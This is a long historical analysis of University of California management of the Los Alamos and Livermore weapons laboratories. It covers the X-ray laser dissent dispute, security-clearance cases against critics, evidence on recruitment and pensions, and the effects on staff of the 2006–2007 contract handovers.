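The best-documented dispute over dissent at either laboratory concerned the X-ray laser, which would have used the energy of a nuclear explosion to shoot down missiles. Roy Woodruff, the manager responsible for the research, clashed with Edward Teller and Teller's colleague Lowell Wood. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reconstructed what each side told Washington.

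On 22 December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, about a nuclear test of the laser. He said that three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Six days later Woodruff drafted a correction saying that the agreement was only qualitative, that many physics questions remained, and that nobody had established a military use for the laser. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, said he would prefer that Woodruff not send it, and Woodruff didn't. Batzel later explained that Keyworth was a physicist who knew the programme and knew Teller was a "technical optimist".

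A year later Teller made larger claims in letters to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He told Nitze that a single laser the size of an executive desk could potentially destroy the entire Soviet land-based missile force. The design was mainly theoretical, and no nuclear test of it had taken place. Woodruff drafted a letter to Nitze saying that such a weapon was "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel again preferred that Woodruff not send it. Batzel told GAO that he had no problem with the comments on the laser, but that the letter also discussed funding, which should go through DOE. He wanted Woodruff to see Nitze in person.

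Woodruff did so in February 1985. They talked for about two hours, and he had ample opportunity to give his views, but he left nothing in writing. He never wrote to McFarlane, because he assumed Batzel would object to that letter too. He met two members of McFarlane's staff, but they did not discuss the laser. Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, that April, and Woodruff then tried to get a meeting with Casey but failed. He resigned as associate director in October.

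At first he did not present the resignation as a protest. The Los Angeles Times article *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab* quotes him as saying it was "absolutely unconnected" to an article in Science about problems with the laser. But in April 1987 he filed a grievance with the university, accusing Batzel of retaliating against him after he resigned. In the letter to President Gardner, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1987), he complained that Teller and Wood had undercut his management of the programme and that Batzel had refused to pass on technical corrections. He also said the laboratory had forced him to resign and reduced him to entry-level status.

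The university eventually gave Woodruff some of what he wanted. It promised him a job of "suitable" status, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading 'Star Wars' Data*. In December 1987, two years after he resigned and eight months after he filed his grievance, he took charge of Livermore's work on verifying arms treaties. He called this "a good move for everybody" in the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1987). In 1990 he moved to Los Alamos and acknowledged to the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the dispute had played a part.

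The university also asked Livermore for a written policy that distinguished official views from personal ones. A senior Livermore official told GAO that the laboratory generally followed the university's tradition of letting individuals express their views inside and outside the laboratory. In this case the tradition helped Teller and Wood more than it helped Woodruff, because they could write to the White House as individual scientists. Woodruff wanted to correct them as the manager responsible, and the director could control what managers wrote on the laboratory's behalf.

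GAO found that Livermore's official reports, including Woodruff's own, contained claims similar to most of those he objected to, which complicates the story of an honest manager correcting exaggerations. In January 1984, for example, he sent Keyworth and others a memorandum describing two of the three measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Livermore scientists who knew the programme disagreed about how accurate the disputed statements were.

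Two investigators for DOE also largely supported the laboratory in 1987. They found that Teller and Wood had given their views as individuals, and that the officials who heard them did not feel misled. One investigator thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but added that fuller documentation of Woodruff's views would have made the record more complete. Both investigators, however, came from the weapons laboratories. George Dacey was president of Sandia, and John Foster had directed Livermore.

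GAO did not try to establish whether the laser claims were true or examine the grievance, so its report doesn't settle whether Livermore punished Woodruff. Hardman (2016), in *UC Berkeley*, writes that five of the eight scientists GAO interviewed said it had misrepresented their opinions, and that Livermore later hired one of the auditors. According to The Scientist, GAO stood by its conclusions and refused a congressman's request to retract the report.

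In March 1989 a House subcommittee under John Dingell opened its own investigation into whether the laboratory had punished a critic. According to Hardman, Dingell complained that university lawyers had obstructed the investigation, including by interviewing potential witnesses before the subcommittee did. Hardman relies heavily on the papers of a Berkeley professor who campaigned against the laboratory's management. An employer's lawyers also often talk to its staff before an investigation. But if Hardman's account is right, the university was helping to defend the laboratory while Congress was investigating it.

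### Hugh DeWitt and the power to classify

Hugh DeWitt, a theoretical physicist at Livermore, persistently criticized the laboratory's claims in public. The Federation of American Scientists gave him an award in 1988 for helping to expose exaggerations about the X-ray laser. His disputes with the authorities concerned secret information, over which the university had less power than it had over Woodruff's job.

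A University of California Academic Senate committee reported in January 1996 that DeWitt had lost his security clearance after being accused of using classified material in a review article, although all of the material had already appeared in the Congressional Record. The committee had interviewed him the previous month. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scientists Clash With Security System* (1996) describes what seems to be a separate dispute, in which DOE disciplined him that February for a public talk he gave at the invitation of its own panel on classification policy. In the talk, he gave the panel examples of information that was already public but that DOE still treated as classified, and this was what DOE penalised him for.

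The 1996 committee found little evidence that the university had protected critics such as DeWitt. The university could reasonably have answered that its contracts gave DOE final authority over security, so it could not restore a clearance alone. It could still have argued for him publicly or helped him challenge the decision, but neither account mentions that it did. DeWitt was not driven out of the laboratory, however. Gould writes in *Hugh Edgar DeWitt* (2014) that DeWitt retired from Livermore in 1996 after more than 39 years and continued his research there as a visiting scientist until shortly before his death.

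A similar case arose in the same months at Argonne National Laboratory, which the University of Chicago ran. Alexander DeVolpi, a physicist and long-standing critic of government secrecy, submitted his official papers to Argonne for security review and got permission to publish them. DOE suspended his clearance anyway, which kept him from attending a meeting in Russia on detecting smuggled nuclear materials. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Argonne had so far declined to get involved, and that DeVolpi might have to pay for his own defence. In April 1996 he and DeWitt jointly asked DOE for protection as whistleblowers.

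James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, fared worse after the university became a partner in the company that ran the laboratory. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Los Alamos's security reviewers approved his article advocating a world without nuclear weapons. Days after it appeared, security staff told him it contained classified information. The laboratory later docked his pay, withdrew his clearance and fired him. The head of NNSA reaffirmed support for academic freedom at the laboratories, and DOE's inspector general agreed to investigate whether the firing was retaliation, according to the Committee of Concerned Scientists' *In Response to CCS Letter, DOE's IG Will Investigate James Doyle's Firing* (2014).

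DeWitt kept a place at his laboratory and Doyle did not, but two cases almost twenty years apart are only weak evidence that a university is a more tolerant employer than a company. DeVolpi's and Doyle's cases show more clearly that a laboratory's permission to publish gave little protection once security officials decided the text was classified.

### Did the university widen the range of views?

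Vice President Frazer claimed that the university connection widened the range of opinion at the laboratories, but Walter Kohn, a member of the 1989 committee, told the press that nobody had ever documented this. Clemmitt's *U. Of California Debates Its Role In Managing Federal Weapons Labs* quotes him as adding that there were "flagrant cases" of the university's laboratories denying freedom of expression.

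Kohn was right that the evidence was missing. Testing Frazer's claim would have required comparing how similar disputes went at laboratories with different operators. Charles Townes came closest when he credited Livermore's management structure with letting its staff contradict the Pentagon over the MX missile, but he was describing one study. The committee concluded only that individuals at the two laboratories were "at least as free" to express their views as staff at similar organisations. Frazer may still have been right, and Kohn's examples don't show that a company would have treated critics better.

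DOE's advisory board had also endorsed the university in 1979, but Physics Today (1979) reports that six board members objected to the study behind the endorsement. They complained that the study group's members had too much in common and that the public had too little chance to contribute. They also thought the report understated and oversimplified the opposition within the university.

The laboratories lacked some of the protections that let professors disagree safely. They did not offer tenure, and scientists' work was judged by division directors rather than by a committee of peers, as it would be on a campus. The 1996 committee also reported allegations that managers at Los Alamos routinely threatened staff with losing their jobs, and surveys there in 1992, 1994 and 1995 found a lack of confidence in senior management. The committee contrasted this with the university's San Francisco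 campus, whose written policy promised to protect anyone who reported questionable research.

Federal officials sometimes opposed open disagreement. In 1987 DOE's assistant secretary for defence programmes said it was inappropriate for a member of Livermore's staff to review the director's testimony. The following year Energy Secretary John Herrington told reporters at Livermore that he favoured freedom of expression inside the laboratory, but not scientists taking opposite sides in public if this would damage the laboratory. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, he said Woodruff's criticism had hurt both the laboratory and the X-ray laser project. The 1989 committee noted that the university had been slow to respond to Herrington, although its leaders justified managing the laboratories partly on the grounds that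 university management brought freedom of expression.

The committee worried more about whether the laboratories as institutions favoured new weapons than about whether individuals could speak. It found no arrangement that would ensure officials heard competing views.

Secrecy could also keep a dissenter's argument from the public even when he was free to make it to officials. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. Ray Kidder, the Livermore designer who later opposed his laboratory on nuclear testing, wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe through an assistant secretary at DOE. He enclosed documents that he thought bore directly on the case, several of them derived from a Soviet physicist's disclosures in 1976. Morland (2002) published the letter with its classification markings, which show that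 it remained secret until May 2001.

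## Did the university connection draw scientists?

The University of California's connection with the weapons laboratories probably helped them keep staff, mainly because the university's pension was generous. The connection also gave Livermore easy access to students at nearby campuses. There is much less evidence that scientists took jobs at Los Alamos or Livermore because a university ran them.

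### Five ways it could have worked

Wartime Los Alamos depended on Oppenheimer and his colleagues recruiting physicists they knew. The university's name can't have attracted many people while its role was secret. Livermore also drew on an existing network when it took its first director, Herbert York, from Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory. These networks existed because leading physicists worked at universities, but another contractor could have gained the same contacts by hiring the same physicists.

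The founders' contacts mattered less once the laboratories had thousands of employees, but the university could attract people in other ways. Its prestige could appeal to scientists, and it could offer them good pensions and other benefits. It could make the laboratories feel like a campus, with seminars, visitors and published research. The laboratories could also recruit the university's students and postdoctoral researchers (scientists in temporary posts after their doctorates).

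| Possible attraction | What it requires | Could a company offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal networks | Well-connected scientists in charge | Yes, by hiring them |
| Prestige and identity | An operator that scientists admire | Only with a scientific reputation of its own |
| Pensions and benefits | Money and the government's approval | Yes |
| Campus-like setting | Visitors, seminars, freedom to publish | Yes, under the same security rules |
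| Students and postdoctoral researchers | Ties with university departments | Mostly, though a university already has them |

Prestige is the hardest of these to copy, but it doesn't require a university. AT&T, which ran Sandia until 1993, also owned Bell Laboratories, where physicists had invented the transistor. A construction or engineering firm with little research of its own would have had much less to offer a physicist who cared about prestige.

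### What staff said

In 1989, employees who volunteered to meet the University of California Academic Senate's special committee agreed that the university's personnel benefits were excellent. All of them supported the university. The committee did not say how many people it met, and it could not hear from scientists who had left or never applied. The employees were also describing what they liked about their current employer, which may not be why they joined.

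The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson likewise reported that Livermore staff valued being able to say they worked for the university, though many had chosen the laboratory's funding and freedom over an academic career. The university's name may have appealed especially to them, because they could give up the search for tenure and still belong to a university. If so, it was a modest attraction on top of the research money.

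Almost all the outside experts the 1989 committee consulted agreed that the university contributed to the quality of the laboratories' work, though several thought the quality did not critically depend on the university.

The National Research Council's 2004 report addressed recruitment more directly. The fifteen scientists and engineers who prepared it visited both laboratories and talked to staff at various levels, who said they were drawn by the importance and difficulty of the work, the unique facilities and the chance to work with excellent colleagues. Another strong motive was the discretionary research fund, which paid for scientists' own long-term ideas.

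Many also mentioned a "university-like environment", meaning that they could talk openly about unclassified science, publish, go to seminars, and work with postdoctoral researchers and visitors from many countries. The Council did not report how many people said so, or how many would have turned down the job without it. Most of these features depended more on money and security rules than on who held the contract. Sandia, for example, had the same kind of discretionary research fund.

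The Council wanted the next operator to have its own scientific strength in most of the laboratories' main fields: physics, chemistry, computational science and materials science. One reason was that the operator's staff could supply contacts for recruiting. A large research university easily meets that condition, while many companies that could manage a big federal site do not. The Council did not conclude, however, that the operator had to be a university.

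### What mattered most to staff

The largest survey from these years covered the whole nuclear weapons complex. Congress feared that the government would run short of weapons specialists after the Cold War, so it set up the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999). This became known as the Chiles Commission after its chairman, a retired admiral. The commission sent a questionnaire to 10,700 people, and 5,733 (54 per cent) replied. It also met over 1,000 employees in about 75 focus groups and at least 100 more in private.

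Challenging work, benefits and job security consistently ranked as the three most important features of a job. These rankings come from people who had stayed, including employees of the companies that ran Sandia and the production plants. They therefore can't show whether staff at Los Alamos and Livermore also cared about the university.

In its twelve recommendations, the commission called for a stronger national commitment to the weapons programme, better planning, simpler lines of authority within DOE, and more freedom for contractors over personnel. None addressed whether a university or a company should run a laboratory. The commission's members included Sidney Drell, who had chaired the university's own laboratory council, and Charles Curtis, who had defended DOE's decision to extend the university's contracts without a competition. Both were well placed to raise the university's value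 to recruitment if they had thought it decisive.

Staff told the commission that their main worries were the government's uncertain commitment to nuclear deterrence, the possible closure of some sites, and the further job cuts they expected. A university could do little about any of these. The National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) reports that the Chiles Commission and a second expert panel both stressed that a weaker national commitment would make it harder to recruit and keep good scientists.

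### Pensions and pay

Benefits were one of the top three concerns in the Chiles survey, and the university offered an unusual one. Laboratory staff belonged to its defined-benefit pension plan, which pays retired employees a guaranteed income. The National Research Council described the plan as "widely believed to be generous" and warned that many employees old enough to retire would probably leave if a new operator offered existing staff less. The laboratories would then lose people with experience of designing and testing nuclear weapons, which nobody could gain any more because testing had stopped.

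GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005) also raised the concern that a new operator with no link to the university might cause early retirements at Los Alamos and affect the laboratory's ability to do its work. NNSA responded by requiring every bidder to offer existing workers the same level of pension benefits.

This is the clearest evidence that the university connection affected staffing. But in its response, NNSA also treated the pension as something any operator could match. A pension is probably better at keeping a 55-year-old weapons designer than at attracting a 28-year-old physicist, who is decades from retirement and may not expect to stay.

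The government had protected staff in a similar way when AT&T gave up Sandia. In 1992 bidders had to offer nearly all regular staff their jobs at their existing salaries, take over their pension plans and recognise their years of service. The National Research Council thought this had worked well. The number of peer-reviewed papers from Sandia rose in the years around the change, and citations per paper stayed fairly constant. These figures don't measure departures, but they also don't suggest that the change of operator damaged the laboratory's science.

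The university had much less freedom over salaries than over pensions. According to the Chiles Commission, DOE controlled its contractors' personnel costs more tightly than any comparable organisation the commission examined outside the DOE complex, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the Naval Research Laboratory and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. The university therefore could not simply outbid companies for staff.

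In July 2000 Los Alamos told NNSA that it was having trouble recruiting computer scientists and that they were leaving at twice the rate of other workers. It asked to raise their base salaries, pay hiring bonuses and cover relocation expenses. According to GAO, NNSA approved the higher salaries and the bonuses in August but refused the relocation benefits. The technology industry was competing hard for the same people, and average starting salaries for computer science graduates had risen by 12 per cent in 1998. The university's name and pension evidently weren't enough to keep computer scientists at Los Alamos when they had well-paid alternatives.

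By January 2001, NNSA was worried enough about scarce skills to add a section on them to both laboratories' contracts. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recruitment and Retention at the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories* (2002), the laboratories responded by offering signing bonuses, flexible schedules and monthly stipends in areas with high turnover. They also matched new staff with employees near retirement, hired more recruiters and worked with other research universities.

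The auditors concluded that the laboratories had met NNSA's objectives but that it was too early to tell whether the measures worked. They gave no figures for hiring or for the share of staff who left each year. They never mentioned the University of California, although it employed everyone the measures were meant to attract and keep. That omission is only weak evidence that the connection didn't matter, because the auditors were checking whether the laboratories had carried out a plan, not why people accepted jobs. But any employer with the government's permission could have taken the same measures.

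### Students and postdoctoral researchers

Livermore used its links with the University of California to find recruits. It sponsored and partly funded joint research with professors and students at several campuses, and many of its scientists met students by teaching parts of science or mathematics classes. Livermore officials told GAO that this had produced good opportunities to recruit. Such contact lets a laboratory judge a student's work over months and lets the student find out what the laboratory is like. But the officials were describing their own programme, and GAO did not report how many hires came from it.

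Los Alamos had the same operator as Livermore but was much farther from the campuses, and few of its research assistants came from them. The National Research Council thought Livermore's location near Stanford, Berkeley and other universities helped it attract and keep staff, but also made them more mobile because the region had so many other research jobs. At Los Alamos, the quality of local schools, child care and jobs for spouses strongly influenced whether scientists came and stayed. Most of Livermore's advantage in recruiting students may therefore have come from its location, and a company running the same site would have had many of the same campuses nearby.

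Applications to Livermore's postdoctoral fellowship show that young scientists were interested in working there. The laboratory started the programme in 1998 and typically received 300 to 400 applications a year for three to five places. By the time of GAO's review, it had appointed 15 fellows, six of whom had become permanent employees. It had also hired about 40 other applicants, so the competition was useful mainly as a way of meeting candidates. The fellowship offered research positions at a well-equipped laboratory, so the number of applications doesn't show how much the university's name helped to attract people.

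The laboratories had a weaker reputation among students than one might expect with such a famous operator. The Chiles Commission talked to students, placement officers and department heads at institutions where the weapons complex had traditionally recruited. It found that most undergraduates in engineering and information technology no longer knew about DOE's laboratories and plants, and that those who did had not associated them with challenging design work. The commission blamed many years of little recruiting, and thought internships and jobs combined with study were among the best remedies.

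Budget cuts explain much of that absence. Between 1993 and 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions, while more than 400 left. The laboratory was shrinking, so the low number of hires doesn't mean that few people wanted to work there. By the end of the decade, more than 60 per cent of the nuclear weapon designers at Los Alamos and Livermore were between 50 and 65. The laboratories had hardly advertised themselves for years, and the university's name could not make up for that.

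### Could a company recruit as well?

Sandia is the most useful comparison because it was a nuclear weapons laboratory under the same federal department, but AT&T ran it until 1993 and Lockheed Martin ran it by the time of GAO's review. It also needed many people with advanced training, whereas only a minority of the specialists at the production plants had postgraduate degrees.

GAO found that the operators of all eight weapons sites recruited in broadly similar ways. Sandia concentrated on 22 universities, which it ranked by academic quality, research investment, past recruiting success and student diversity. It sent teams of managers, recruiters and alumni to these campuses. Each year it offered about 1,200 internships, split roughly evenly between undergraduates and graduate students, and gave permanent jobs to about 15 per cent of the interns, or around 180 people. It also paid some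 new employees' tuition for a master's degree.

A company could therefore build close ties with universities. Sandia also hired enough people. From fiscal 2000 to 2003 it hired 866 workers with skills that NNSA considered critical to the weapons programme, while 438 left. GAO could not get comparable figures from Los Alamos or Livermore, because they hired few or no people directly into such positions.

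The table shows the three laboratories' critically skilled workers in fiscal 2003. The last row is calculated from GAO's figures.

| | Livermore | Los Alamos | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | University of California | University of California | Lockheed Martin |
| Main weapons work | Research and design | Research and design | Engineering |
| Critically skilled workers | 1,372 | 1,990 | 2,553 |
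| Scientists | 754 | 549 | 649 |
| Engineers | 310 | 441 | 803 |
| Scientists per engineer | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Sandia's success in hiring engineers doesn't rule out an effect of university management on the recruitment of physicists. Sandia had more engineers than scientists, while Livermore had more than twice as many scientists as engineers. The Chiles Commission found that the weapons complex generally recruited physicists with doctorates, but often recruited engineers with bachelor's or master's degrees. Whether a university ran the laboratory might matter more to a physicist choosing between a laboratory and a professorship than to an engineer choosing between Sandia and an aerospace company.

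Location also complicates the comparison. Sandia's main site is in the city of Albuquerque, while Los Alamos is isolated and Livermore employees faced the San Francisco Bay Area's high house prices. Sandia also had a smaller site in the town of Livermore. Comparing recruitment there with that at Lawrence Livermore would remove much of the difference in location, but GAO's figures combine Sandia's sites.

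Pay and benefits would also have to be equal. If a scientist chose Livermore over Sandia for its pension, the university connection would have helped, but only through a benefit that Lockheed Martin could also have offered. The best test would be to find similar scientists with offers from both laboratories and compare which offers they accepted. It would also need to measure the quality of recruits, because a laboratory can fill every post and still lose its preferred candidates.

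Staff rarely left either university-run or company-run sites, at least while their benefits were secure, which suggests that the operator had little room to affect how many people left. Across the eight sites, about 3.9 per cent of critically skilled workers left each year between fiscal 2000 and 2003, and no site had a rate above 5.4 per cent. Dividing Sandia's average annual departures by its 2003 workforce gives a rate of about 4.3 per cent. Data are missing for Los Alamos in the first two years and for Livermore in the first.

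### Did the connection put anyone off?

The laboratories grew despite the disputes on campus. The 1989 committee's figures imply that Los Alamos and Livermore grew from about 2,800 professional staff in 1960 to about 6,500 in 1988, despite the Vietnam protests, two critical faculty reports and repeated disputes among the Regents. Larger budgets made this growth possible. The totals don't show whether some of the best candidates stayed away, or whether those candidates would have come if a company had run the laboratories.

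Some people were probably reluctant to work on nuclear weapons no matter who ran the laboratories. The Chiles Commission found some evidence that women were less willing than men to seek jobs in the weapons programme, and that female students knew less about the programme than male students did. Women earned nearly 17 per cent of undergraduate engineering degrees by 1995, up from barely 2 per cent in 1977, so their reluctance mattered more for recruitment than it once had. The commission did not link this reluctance to the university.

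Secrecy also limited how much a university could help. A university operator's main advantage was its access to graduate students, but many of them could not take the jobs because classified weapons work generally required American citizenship. In 1997 more than 40 per cent of graduate students in electrical engineering in the United States came from abroad. New employees typically waited one or two years for a security clearance, often doing unclassified work unrelated to what they had been hired for, and the Chiles Commission thought this discouraged them.

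Some staff worried about losing the university as their employer, and this worry seems to have been stronger than any reluctance among recruits to work for it. The National Research Council expected the competition for the contracts to lead many people to consider retiring or leaving, whoever won. It advised NNSA to answer employees' questions about jobs and benefits as soon as it invited bids, and urged any new operator not to make hasty changes.

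## What happened to staff after the university lost sole control?

The handovers at Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007 are a before-and-after test of whether scientists had stayed because of the university. Staff kept maintaining the same weapons at the same sites, but the University of California no longer employed them. If the university's role had been keeping them there, more of them than usual should have left.

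The competition for Los Alamos began because Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham held the university responsible for the "systemic management failures" of 2002, as Physics Today's *LANL Contract to Open for Bid* (2003) reported.

Many things changed at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the university losing sole control. Staff got a new employer and a new pension plan on the same day. Industrial partners brought in their own managers, and the Daily Bruin (2006) reported that 16 of the 20 new leaders at Los Alamos came from outside the laboratory. The government paid a much larger fee, and at Los Alamos the operator also had to pay a state tax. Livermore laid people off. The university also remained a partner in both companies, so the test can't be used to judge what would have happened if it had left altogether.

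### The predicted exodus

In early 2003 the university's supporters warned that a change of management risked "an exodus of top scientists", according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). The university's president, Richard Atkinson, was more guarded when he testified at a House hearing that May, the day after the government announced the competition. He said that scientists who spent their careers at the laboratory became somewhat isolated from the wider scientific community, which made their association with the university "extremely important to them" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Review of the University of California's Management Contract for Los Alamos*, 2003). Employees also benefited financially because their children could attend the University of California at in-state fees, and Atkinson said that senior scientists' children often had two or three of its degrees.

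Representative George Radanovich of California was worried about losing talent, but pointed out that Sandia and Brookhaven, another federal laboratory, had changed operators without losing theirs, and asked why Los Alamos would be different. Atkinson replied that opinions differed on whether the science at those laboratories had suffered.

Three years later, the exodus did not seem to have happened. In May 2006, Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006) relayed a newspaper report that about 95 per cent of Los Alamos employees had responded to job offers from LANS, the new operator. That figure could include people who declined, and neither LANS nor the press seems to have published how many accepted.

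Nearly all staff had a reason to reply to the job offer. The government had guaranteed all current staff a job at the same pay with similar benefits, according to the Daily Bruin (2006), although LANS would replace some senior managers. The laboratory's staff newsletter gave 15 May as the deadline for replies. Someone who planned to leave within a year would still have had good reason to accept, so even a count of acceptances would not show how many people wanted to stay.

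The 95 per cent figure also excludes staff who left before LANS arrived, and Los Alamos had given its staff plenty of reasons to leave by then. In July 2004 its director, the retired vice admiral George "Pete" Nanos, stopped all work after two classified disks went missing and a laser injured an intern's eye. The shutdown lasted nearly seven months. It cost between $120 million and almost $370 million, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Los Alamos Culture, Management Still a Concern, Witnesses Say*. Rankin's *Los Alamos scientists face future* reported that many scientists celebrated when Nanos resigned in May 2005, but also that many might retire early.

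All of this happened while the university was still the sole operator. Nobody seems to have published a count of retirements by month and reason, so it is hard to interpret any single departure. A scientist who left in 2005 could have been tired of Nanos, anxious about the pension, or ready to retire.

NNSA tried to keep staff from leaving over the pension. It received more than 1,300 comments on LANS's proposed pay and benefits, and in March 2006 it found the plan "substantially equivalent" to the university's, according to the newsletter. Livermore staff may have got a worse deal a year later. An anonymous commenter on a staff blog, LANL: The Rest of the Story (2007), wrote that members of one of Livermore's two new plans would have to pay in 5 per cent of their salary. At the 2003 hearing the university had said that neither its employees nor the government had paid into its plan for ten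 years, so if the commenter was right, some Livermore scientists could have taken home less on the same salary.

### What the new contracts cost

The new contracts were much more expensive, and much of the extra money came out of the laboratories' own budgets. A 2013 National Academies study found that the university, as sole manager, had received a fee of less than $10 million a year for each laboratory. Under the new companies, the fee grew to about $60 million a year at Los Alamos and $40 million at Livermore. Sandia's fee had stayed at roughly $25 million a year since 1993.

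The annual figures come from *It's a Bumpy Ride to Private Management for Los Alamos, Livermore*, which Lucibella and Levine wrote for the American Physical Society's newspaper four years after the first handover. The last column shows the most the university received in any year as sole operator.

| Laboratory | Fee in 2008 | Fee in 2009 | University's highest annual fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $63 million | $72 million | $7.65 million (1998) |
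| Livermore | $30.9 million | $47 million | $6.75 million (2005) |

The tax cost Los Alamos even more than the fee. New Mexico taxes the gross receipts of businesses, but the university was exempt as a public institution. LANS was not a public body, so it paid the state between $74 million and $91 million a year, regardless of how well it managed the science. In California, LLNS paid only $87,000 in 2009.

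In September 2006 the new director, Michael Anastasio, told staff that pay and benefits, the tax and the fee could add about $175 million to the laboratory's costs while its budget stayed flat. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *All-Employee Meeting* (2006), his managers planned for a 10 per cent cut in overhead budgets, but he protected the discretionary research fund and promised not to lay off the laboratory's own employees. The job cuts were made among workers supplied by outside contractors. He expected about 350 of them to lose overhead jobs, and perhaps a couple of hundred more to lose jobs in the programmes.

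Estimates of the transfer's cost to Livermore varied widely. A spokeswoman said in 2008 that it had brought $180 million in unexpected costs. The laboratory's director, George Miller, later told the National Academies that it had raised overhead by $130 million, while the estimate in the Academies' study was $70 million. According to the study, costs before and after the change were difficult to compare on the same basis.

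NNSA's office at Livermore told the study committee that the government was now contributing less to the university's pension system, which offset much of the increase in fees and pension costs. But the government kept those savings, so the laboratory still had less to spend on research. The fee was a fairly small part of the problem. Livermore's fee had risen by about $35 million in fiscal 2011, about 3 per cent of the $1.153 billion that DOE gave the laboratory for work involving science and engineering the year before.

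### The Livermore layoffs

Livermore laid off 440 people on 22 and 23 May 2008, less than eight months after LLNS took over. *Layoffs at nuke lab stir fears of a brain drain* (Lindlaw, 2008) reported that those laid off included about 60 engineers, 30 physicists and 15 chemists, all of whom had worked there for at least 20 years. Some had taken part in nuclear tests, so the laboratory lost experience it could not replace.

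One of them was Ken Sale, a 51-year-old physicist who had worked on weapons testing and nuclear detection. He was due one week's pay for each of his 23 years of service. The laboratory took away his badge at once and had him escorted off the site. He doubted he would find full employment, because his experience had few uses outside that narrow field.

The layoffs accounted for only about a quarter of the reduction in Livermore's staff. Lindlaw reported that attrition and layoffs had cut a workforce of 8,000 by about 1,800. Lucibella and Levine reported a fall from about 9,000 to 7,000, with almost 1,500 people accepting buyouts. The two accounts differ on Livermore's original size, but in both it lost more than a fifth of its staff.

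Livermore's staff shrank because the laboratory was short of money and pushed people out or paid them to leave. Its decline therefore does not support the prediction that scientists would leave because they missed the university. Congress had cut $100 million from the laboratory's budget for fiscal 2008, on top of the costs of the transfer. Those costs made up nearly two thirds of the shortfall if the spokeswoman's figure of $180 million is right, or about two fifths on the National Academies' estimate of $70 million. The transfer probably did lead to job losses by adding to the shortfall.

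The decline had also begun before the university lost sole control. Lindlaw's figure of 1,800 covers the two and a half years before June 2008, and the university was still the sole operator for most of that time. Other laboratories were cutting jobs too, including Sandia, which planned to shed dozens of workers even though its operator had not changed.

Los Alamos got through a similar budget shortfall without large layoffs. Physics Today's *450 LANL employees apply to voluntarily leave* (2007) reports that about 450 employees had applied to leave by December 2007. It attributes the laboratory's $170 million shortfall to budget cuts and the transfer to a for-profit operator. Livermore had also sought voluntary departures, but its spokeswoman said too few employees volunteered.

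### What the National Academies found in 2013

The National Academies committee visited all three weapons laboratories and talked with dozens of scientists and engineers. It found no increase in departures, apart from the job cuts at Livermore, and concluded that the laboratories still seemed to be recruiting successfully. But most of its figures came from what individual employees told it.

| Measure | Figure | Where it came from |
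|---|---|---|
| Attrition at Los Alamos | About 4% a year | One senior scientist |
| Attrition at Livermore | Peaked at about 5% a year, then fell | One senior manager's estimate |
| Computing job offers accepted at Livermore | Down from 98% to about 80% | One manager who recruits |
| Applicants for a posting at "the laboratories" | Down from 40 to between 10 and 12 | One senior person at Sandia |
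| Hires at Sandia | About 700 in 2010 | Unnamed speaker |
| Postdoctoral programme at Los Alamos | Largest ever | Unnamed speaker |

The attrition figures look similar to GAO's rate of about 3.9 per cent a year from before the handovers, although GAO counted only critically skilled workers at all eight weapons sites. The Livermore manager's 5 per cent must exclude the worst of the job cuts. The laboratory's workforce of 8,000 shrank by 1,800 in two and a half years, so departures must have averaged about 9 per cent a year even if it hired nobody.

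Attrition was low after 2008, but some scientists may have disliked the new arrangements and stayed because they couldn't find better jobs. The committee thought the weak economy might be discouraging people from changing careers, and expected retention to become harder when other jobs were easier to find.

The fall in accepted computing offers is the most suggestive sign of a lasting effect on recruitment. The acceptance rate dropped from 98 to 80 per cent, so the share of candidates who turned Livermore down rose from one in fifty to one in five. But 80 per cent was typical for the laboratory as a whole, so computing may have returned to normal after some unusually good years. Livermore also had to compete with companies such as Google, and a pay freeze made its offers less attractive. Los Alamos had already struggled to recruit and keep computer scientists in 2000, when the university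 still ran it alone.

The person at Sandia who described the fall in applicants attributed it partly to a shrinking supply of qualified American citizens. Lockheed Martin had run Sandia since 1993, so the university's loss of control elsewhere can't explain a decline there. But this person spoke of "the laboratories" in general, and the study did not give separate numbers for each, so applications could have fallen further at Los Alamos and Livermore than at Sandia.

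### Did the handovers damage morale and science?

Many people at the laboratories thought the change had done serious harm. The National Academies committee reported a widespread belief among staff that the new contracts did not benefit them. It cited testimony from Jeff Colvin of UPTE, a staff union, and "The Assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory", a 2011 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Hugh Gusterson, the anthropologist who had studied Livermore.

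Lucibella and Levine heard the same from current and former employees, many of whom would not give their names for fear of repercussions. The employees said that science no longer came first and that managers had become intensely risk-averse. Critics said the contracts encouraged staff to avoid research that might fail, and even to underreport accidents, because bad results could reduce the operator's fee. Outsiders could not easily check this because, from 2009, the companies published one-page summaries of their performance evaluations instead of reports more than fifty pages long.

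Terry Wallace, who led science at Los Alamos, agreed that morale was a problem and blamed the contract. The government had asked bidders to be good stewards of science, he said, but its annual contract rewarded compliance with federal regulations. "There are no DOE regulations about science," he told Lucibella and Levine, but he said there were many about running a conference or buying bottled water. The National Academies study supports part of his complaint, since typically no more than 10 per cent of the performance fee depended specifically on the quality of science and engineering.

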